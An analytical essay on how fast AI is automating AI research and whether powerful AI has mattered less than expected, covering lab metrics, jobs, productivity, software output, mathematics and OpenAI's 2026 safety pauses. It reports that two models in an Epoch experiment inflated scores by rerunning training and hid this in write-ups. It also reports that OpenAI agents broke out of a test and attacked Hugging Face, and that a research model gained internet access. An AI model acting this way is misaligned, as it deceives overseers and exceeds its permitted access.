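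The agents may have improved less than these figures suggest. Researchers learn which jobs agents do well and hand over more of those, so success can rise even if the agents stay the same. The figures also cover only tasks that somebody chose to delegate, so they do not mean that agents did 46 percent of OpenAI's research.

The company's use of agents grew faster still. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, 62 percent more than in September, and the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000 worth. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, found similarly rapid growth. But spending doesn't measure how much the research produced, and some of the increase came from researchers switching to more expensive models.

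The researchers seem to value agents highly. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40 percent of the team's staff to keep frontier agents for three months. If six people with agents are worth at least ten without them, agents make each person at least two thirds more productive. This is an opinion about a hypothetical trade, but the respondents use the technology every day.

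Interviews with the researchers were more mixed. The Rundown AI reports that they criticised the agents' judgement and complained about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra's development, but said that OpenAI's Codex had helped produce key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. If that is right, AI had begun to contribute ideas as well as labour to the next model. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

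Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed publishing how much AI research AI itself performs, along with measures of human oversight and computing use. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad instruction, under human supervision. Claude also supplied some of the ratings behind the estimate.

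Even if AI does a large share of the work, the speed-up is limited when people still have to do the rest. Suppose the tasks in a project must be done one after another. If AI does 26 percent of them instantly and the others take as long as before, the project goes only 1.35 times as fast. At 50 percent it goes twice as fast, and at 90 percent ten times. Automating the last few tasks therefore speeds up the project far more than automating the first few. People also use AI for tasks they lead themselves, so the actual speed-up in August was probably larger than 1.35 times.

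METR's estimate for Anthropic was indeed higher. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen people and studied internal data. They estimated that Anthropic's models had improved on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, though other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. When METR included other developers' models, the figure was 1.4 instead of 1.9. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models, so the difference is weak evidence that Anthropic was pulling away.

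Epoch AI tested more directly whether AI could do a whole research project alone. Owen and Bye gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each the equivalent of 3,000 hours on one chip and asked them to invent a better method of post-training. They compared the results with a human method that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain, but it was slow, and adjusting for time reduced the figure to 15 percent. Fable 5 found no real improvement.

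Both models then made their results look better than they were by repeating almost identical training runs until chance produced a higher score. Their reasoning shows that they knew this was misleading. Sol left the repeats out of its write-up, and Fable 5 barely mentioned them. A laboratory that relied on such models for research would have to check everything they did, which would use up much of the time they saved.

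GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had memorised details of the human method and still did not match it, so carrying out a good idea was evidently difficult, as well as finding one. The result is strong evidence that AI could not yet run the loop alone, at least with a modest budget and a single problem. It is weaker evidence about AI work inside the laboratories, where people steer the agents and the models are newer.

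Even a fully automated loop of AI improving AI might not sustain itself. Naam (2026), in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, estimates that the effect of each improvement on the next would have to be five to ten times stronger. On a simple reading, each improvement now leads to another that is only a tenth to a fifth as large, so the later improvements shrink toward zero and together add 11 to 25 percent to the original gain. He argues that progress needs exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be necessary just to maintain the current pace.

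Naam wrote this in September and also argued that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's findings in November make faster progress more likely, but they don't contradict him, because research can become twice as fast without continuing to accelerate. Epoch AI found a similar change in 2024, when progress on its index went from about 8 to about 15 points a year. In the two-laboratory example, if capability doubled every two months instead of every four, and the follower got the same boost three months after the leader, the leader's capability would rise from 1.68 to 2.83 times the follower's and then stay at that ratio.

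People inside OpenAI are less sure that this will last. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called in September for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. OpenAI published a description of its accelerating research the same weekend.

### Who gets the money

A laboratory can lead in technology without keeping much of that technology's value. In 2019 Altman thought AGI might capture the light cone of all future value. In a 28 July 2026 interview on the podcast Invest Like the Best, he described something much closer to an electricity company. He said OpenAI would sell intelligence as cheaply and plentifully as possible and had no wish to take over every business that used it.

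He expected intelligence to become a commodity. He thought OpenAI's lasting advantages would be the scale of its computing, its place in customers' daily work, a familiar brand and steadily falling costs. 龙 reported that he would rather competitors did not distil OpenAI's models, but that this was not among his ten biggest worries. He expected a modest margin on trillions of dollars of revenue. At 5 percent, $2 trillion of revenue would yield $100 billion, the figure in the reported profit test for AGI.

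If the price of a given level of intelligence keeps falling about tenfold a year, as Altman repeated in an interview quoted by The AI Corner, it drops 44 percent in three months. A laboratory with a three-month lead can charge extra for a new ability until its rival catches up, but by then the ability sells for little more than half its original price. The laboratory has to earn back each model's training costs in the short time before a better or cheaper one replaces it.

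Lower prices can still bring in more money if they make enough new uses worthwhile. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) describes this as what drives the company's business, with cheaper AI leading to wider use, which brings in revenue. But if prices fall tenfold, customers have to buy ten times as much just to keep revenue level. Revenue of $2 trillion would be about 500 times what OpenAI expected for 2024. Altman also had a reason to promise enormous revenue, since the company was preparing to sell shares. His promise of modest margins is more believable because it was less obviously in his interest.

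If he is right, most of the gains will go to the people and businesses that use AI. But cheap competitors limit what a laboratory can charge only for abilities they also have. In 2025 Altman told Cowen that most of the money would eventually come from models that nobody else could match. A laboratory could even keep such a model to itself and sell the medicines, chip designs or software that it produced.

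Profits are a poor guide to an AI company's power. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said that getting AI to do AI research was the company's top priority by a wide margin, ahead of making models that sell, according to a social media post that appears in the introduction to Naam's essay. A company with that priority could spend nearly everything it earned on computing for its own research, so its profits would look small even while its technical lead grew.

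## Whether powerful AI has mattered less than expected on arrival

In December 2024 Altman told the DealBook Summit that AGI would come sooner than most people thought and "matter much less". Testing that prediction requires an arrival date, a period to observe and a measure of how much AI matters. Altman gave only a rough period, saying that perhaps not much would change in the first couple of years.

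Whether the prediction can be judged yet depends on when AGI arrived. Anyone who counts GPT-4 as an AGI can say that the first two years ended quietly in March 2025, but Altman did not count it. If AGI arrived with the models of late 2025, as he suggested that December, the two years last until the end of 2027. If it arrived with GPT-6 Astra, as Brockman thought, they last until September 2028. It is therefore too early to judge the prediction on either date that OpenAI's leaders have proposed. Most of the economic data also stop around June 2026, before Astra, so they can show only whether increasingly capable AI had disrupted the economy by then.

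### Jobs, especially for the young

American unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, which is low by historical standards. The rate had fallen by a tenth of a point, mainly because the workforce shrank by about 178,000 people, as Rainey (2026) reported in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. These figures rule out mass unemployment, but they can miss effects of AI, because the unemployment rate leaves out anyone who has stopped looking for work and a national total can hide large changes in a few occupations.

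In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for such changes in records from the payroll company ADP. They followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of firms, and sorted occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks were to AI. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. Even in the most exposed group, employment rose by about 4 percent.

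Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of jobs and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Their employment in exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap had been 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

The declines came mostly from firms not hiring young people rather than dismissing them, and were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to assist with them. The gap remained when the researchers excluded technology firms. But it shrank when they controlled for education, some of it opened before ChatGPT's release, and national surveys show a weaker pattern. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore do not present the gap as an estimate of AI's effect.

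Evidence from other countries is mixed. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. In Canada, Mehdi and Frenette's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) found that employment generally grew up to December 2025, regardless of an occupation's exposure. Growth was weaker for people under 30, according to Academica's *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce*.

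A later Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI caused the fall in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. The news site Head Topics reported that hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which is a good reason not to blame AI for the whole decline. A general slump could still hide a smaller effect of AI, and Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* mentions the Canadian group's own finding that employers were more likely to cut junior roles because of AI.

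### Building AI and benefiting from it

By late 2026, AI had affected American output mainly through the money companies spent on building it. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate what would have happened if spending on data centres and their equipment had stayed on its earlier trend.

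By the third quarter of 2026, the extra spending had reached 1.3 percent of GDP. About 1 point of that went to imported equipment, which does not add to American GDP, so the buildout had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent and lowered unemployment by about 0.1 percentage points. The accompanying stock market boom also encouraged people to spend more. With that included, GDP was about 0.6 percent higher and unemployment about 0.3 points lower.

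Furman left any gain in productivity out of these estimates, so they would be the same if nobody ever used the data centres. He thought there were signs of such a gain, but called them "debatable and not large". In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, the Federal Reserve Board economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly thought that the recent rise in American productivity growth mostly predated generative AI. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that the apparent technology boom disappears after adjusting for how intensively firms are using their existing capacity.

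Carollo and colleagues did find that AI affected ordinary households in one way, through higher prices. Demand from data centres sharply raised the price of memory chips. Software prices rose too, perhaps partly because of new AI features, and together these increases raised overall inflation. Some people may therefore have paid higher prices because of powerful AI before they benefited much from it.

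### Much more code, slightly more software

Programming is a good place to look for AI's benefits because programmers adopted it early and their work leaves detailed records. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The tools were autocomplete that suggests code as a person types, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three.

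| Stage of the work | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180 percent, while releases rose by only 30 percent. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the estimate for releases leaves out agents that work alone, because they can't release software themselves.

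Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. This number measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

At a value of 0.25, more code can do little to make up for a shortage of human review. If the two matter equally at the start and the amount of review stays fixed, the standard formula implies that doubling the code raises output by about 21 percent, and unlimited code raises it by only 26 percent. Any further gain has to come from faster review, whether AI does the reviewing or people organise it better.

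The extra software didn't attract many extra users either. Demirer and colleagues studied four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. More new apps appeared overall, but total use of apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The new apps may have been poor, or people may have had trouble finding them.

The research leaves out most of the software that companies write for their own use, and it dates from May 2026, before the autumn's stronger agents. It is still the clearest evidence that AI can transform a task without doing nearly as much for the finished product.

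### Altman's explanation

Altman told David Senra in August 2026 that he had expected the software business to be "up for grabs right away" after GPT-4, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI*. Instead, people kept buying from the same companies and using their tools in the same way.

Altman had assumed that organisations would rebuild their work around new models almost as fast as the models improved, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). But a business first has to change its software, decide which data an AI may see, satisfy its compliance rules and agree on who is responsible for what. It also has to find the money and consider what its customers expect.

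Altman himself was the most telling example. He has OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and every reason to use it, yet he still copied and pasted by hand and handled email the old way, 虎嗅网 reported. He said some part of his brain seemed to regard these chores as real work. He also thought the product was not yet good enough to change his habits.

If habit is the problem, people may change their ways without any improvement in AI, whereas a problem with the product would mean the economy has been slow because AI could not yet do enough of the job. The admission is believable because a company that sells AI would rather report that customers are transforming themselves. But blaming inertia also reflects better on OpenAI's products than saying that they don't yet do what customers need. Demirer and colleagues' results fit both explanations, since review is slow partly because of how firms organise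 it and partly because people don't trust AI to do it.

### The case that AGI is not a milestone

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had put delays of this kind at the centre of an argument more than a year earlier. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AGI is not a milestone*, wrote that no level of capability would produce sudden effects across society. They contrasted AGI with the atomic bomb. Everyone can see when a bomb has exploded, and it changes the world at once. They expected AGI to do neither, for three reasons:

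- AI changes the economy only when businesses adopt it, and that takes new products, training, reorganisation and laws. Electricity, computers and the internet all took decades to spread.
- As AI makes some tasks cheap, people move to tasks that it can't yet do, so the set of jobs that AI has to outperform keeps changing.
- A system's capability differs from its power, which depends on what people allow it to do. They can keep a very capable system under supervision.

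They also criticised OpenAI's definition of AGI. Whether AI outperforms people at most economically valuable work depends on how the world uses it, so nobody can find out by testing a model in a laboratory. An AI can't replace a medical researcher, for example, if society doesn't let it run experiments on patients. They concluded that people could recognise AGI only after seeing its effects.

Altman agrees with much of this, including the slow adoption and the lack of a clear threshold. But he expects an upheaval after the quiet period, while Narayanan and Kapoor think even a long-term transformation of the economy is uncertain. A calm first few years would be consistent with both views.

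Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for effects that need customers and managers to cooperate. It is weaker for systems that acquire power nobody gave them, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. Narayanan and Kapoor expected companies to have strong business reasons not to deploy AI without adequate oversight, but OpenAI had not deployed most of those agents, so the danger came before any customer could object. Narayanan and Kapoor also conceded that recursive self-improvement might bring sudden changes and called for early warning systems, though they thought definitions of AGI did not capture that risk.

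### Mathematics and software security

The strongest evidence that powerful AI has already mattered comes from mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four. Counterexamples made up only about a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

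In 2025 Altman said that AI doing science would be "a real change to the world". By that standard, AI has had a large effect. Carollo and colleagues cite its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as an example of AI speeding up research. But the solution has changed few people's lives. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that producing new findings was not the real bottleneck in science, and it may take years for these results to lead to anything outside mathematics.

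Mathematics also has unusually few practical delays. A proof needs no customers, factories or clinical trials, and a computer can check it. The field therefore gives a good idea of how quickly AI can produce results when almost nothing else slows it down, but it is a poor guide to medicine, where a promising drug still needs years of testing.

In computer security, inertia slows fixing flaws more than finding them. An AI can find a flaw in a widely used program in an afternoon, but then everybody who runs the program has to update it. AI had found such flaws in PHP by October 2026. The Associated Press (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, reported that organisations were racing to patch flaws that AI had discovered, and that hurried patches could cause failures. The US director of national intelligence blamed such patching for an outage at the National Security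 Agency that November. The government and the companies affected saw no evidence that a cyberattack had caused that month's outages.

Altman was grateful for inertia because it slowed disruption, but inertia can also make disruption worse. A hospital or town council that takes months to install a security update stays exposed for all that time, even if it has never used AI.

### Did the safety concerns wait?

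At DealBook, Altman also said that many safety concerns "don't come at the AGI moment". OpenAI's conduct in 2026 offers a test of that claim. On 18 August the company announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, 2026). It launched Astra on 3 September. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it paused training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

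OpenAI announced one pause 16 days before Astra and began another 17 days after it. If AGI arrived with Astra, the safety concerns came at almost exactly the AGI moment. This does not strictly refute Altman, who said only that many of the concerns would come later, but it removes most of the reassurance that listeners could have taken from his remark.

He can reasonably argue that the most worrying behaviour came from research models that OpenAI had not released. Those models may already have been partway from AGI to superintelligence, the stage he had said was dangerous. But a laboratory trains its next model before the public has seen the last one, so the arrival of AGI overlaps with the move beyond it. By the time OpenAI's president was welcoming reporters to the AGI era, its researchers were already dealing with the next stage.

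The prediction is more accurate if AGI arrived in late 2025, because the first pause would then have come about eight months after AGI, though that is still not long to prepare. The pauses also support Narayanan and Kapoor on one point, since OpenAI paused in September because of a particular failure, not because anyone had declared AGI.

Altman sounded less relaxed by then. On 2 September, the day before the launch, he told Axios that the next generation of models was "going to be sobering for everybody" and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". He suspected that progress on alignment and safety would set OpenAI's pace from then on. OpenAI's eleven-day pause in work that September supported this, though the company still released a stronger model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Warning about how powerful the next models will be also advertises them, but the pause suggests that Altman's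 warning was more than advertising.

In the same interview Altman said that things had so far "gone better than people thought". He had made a similar argument to Senra, saying that in 2015 people thought either that nobody could build something like AGI within ten years or that building it would destroy the world. He argued that OpenAI had since built something close to what they had in mind, the disaster had not happened, and people should change their forecasts (虎嗅网). This is a fair criticism of anyone who predicted disaster at the present level of capability. It is a much weaker criticism of those who expected the danger to come from superintelligence, as Altman did. He also accepted that the work would get harder from here.

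### Slow effects or small ones?

The economic effects of AI may have been small so far because businesses are still learning to use it, or they may stay small even after businesses have learned. These two possibilities look almost the same in national statistics in the early years, especially since most American firms were using AI lightly or not at all in 2026.

A slow effect can still become large. In July 2026 Furman told the Chinese business news outlet Yicai that he expected labour productivity growth to rise from about 1.5 percent a year to about 2.5 percent, well short of the 10 percent that some people in Silicon Valley hoped for. An extra percentage point is hard to see in one year's figures, but it would make output per hour about 10 percent higher after ten years than it would otherwise have been, and about 34 percent higher after thirty.

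But growth might not stay higher for that long. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) point out that the light bulb made people permanently more productive but stopped adding to growth once everyone had one. Electric generators added to growth for longer because they led to many other inventions, and microscopes did so because they helped scientists make further discoveries. The mathematical results are early evidence that AI may resemble the microscope. The app stores have more products but no more use, which makes AI look closer to the light bulb or something weaker.

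Several observations could help to separate slow effects from small ones:

| What to watch | If the effects are slow | If the effects are small |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that have reorganised around AI | They pull further ahead of similar firms each year | They gain little beyond some cheaper tasks |
| New firms with no old habits | They take customers from established firms | They do no better than new firms did before |
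| Releases by programmers who keep the same AI tools | They keep rising as teams reorganise | They level off soon after adoption |
| The employment gap among young workers | It spreads to older workers and more occupations | It stops widening or closes |

The evidence so far is mixed on whether AI's effect is just slow to appear. Furman estimated that perhaps 10 percent of firms had worked out how to use AI and become much more productive. Most had not used it seriously, and some had become less productive because they were paying people to experiment with it. The gap among young workers widened by four points in about a year, which also fits a slow effect that is still growing. But makers of new apps have no old organisation to slow them down, and they still haven't increased the total use of apps.

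Economists use the term J-curve for productivity that falls before it rises. This plausibly happens when firms invest in learning, but people can also use it to excuse any disappointing result by saying that the rise is still to come. Better models also make the explanation hard to test. If releases go up next year, it may be because firms have adapted or because AI has improved. Researchers could separate the two by comparing firms that use the same model but adopted AI at different times. If firms with several years' experience do no better than newcomers, inertia will no longer be a convincing explanation.
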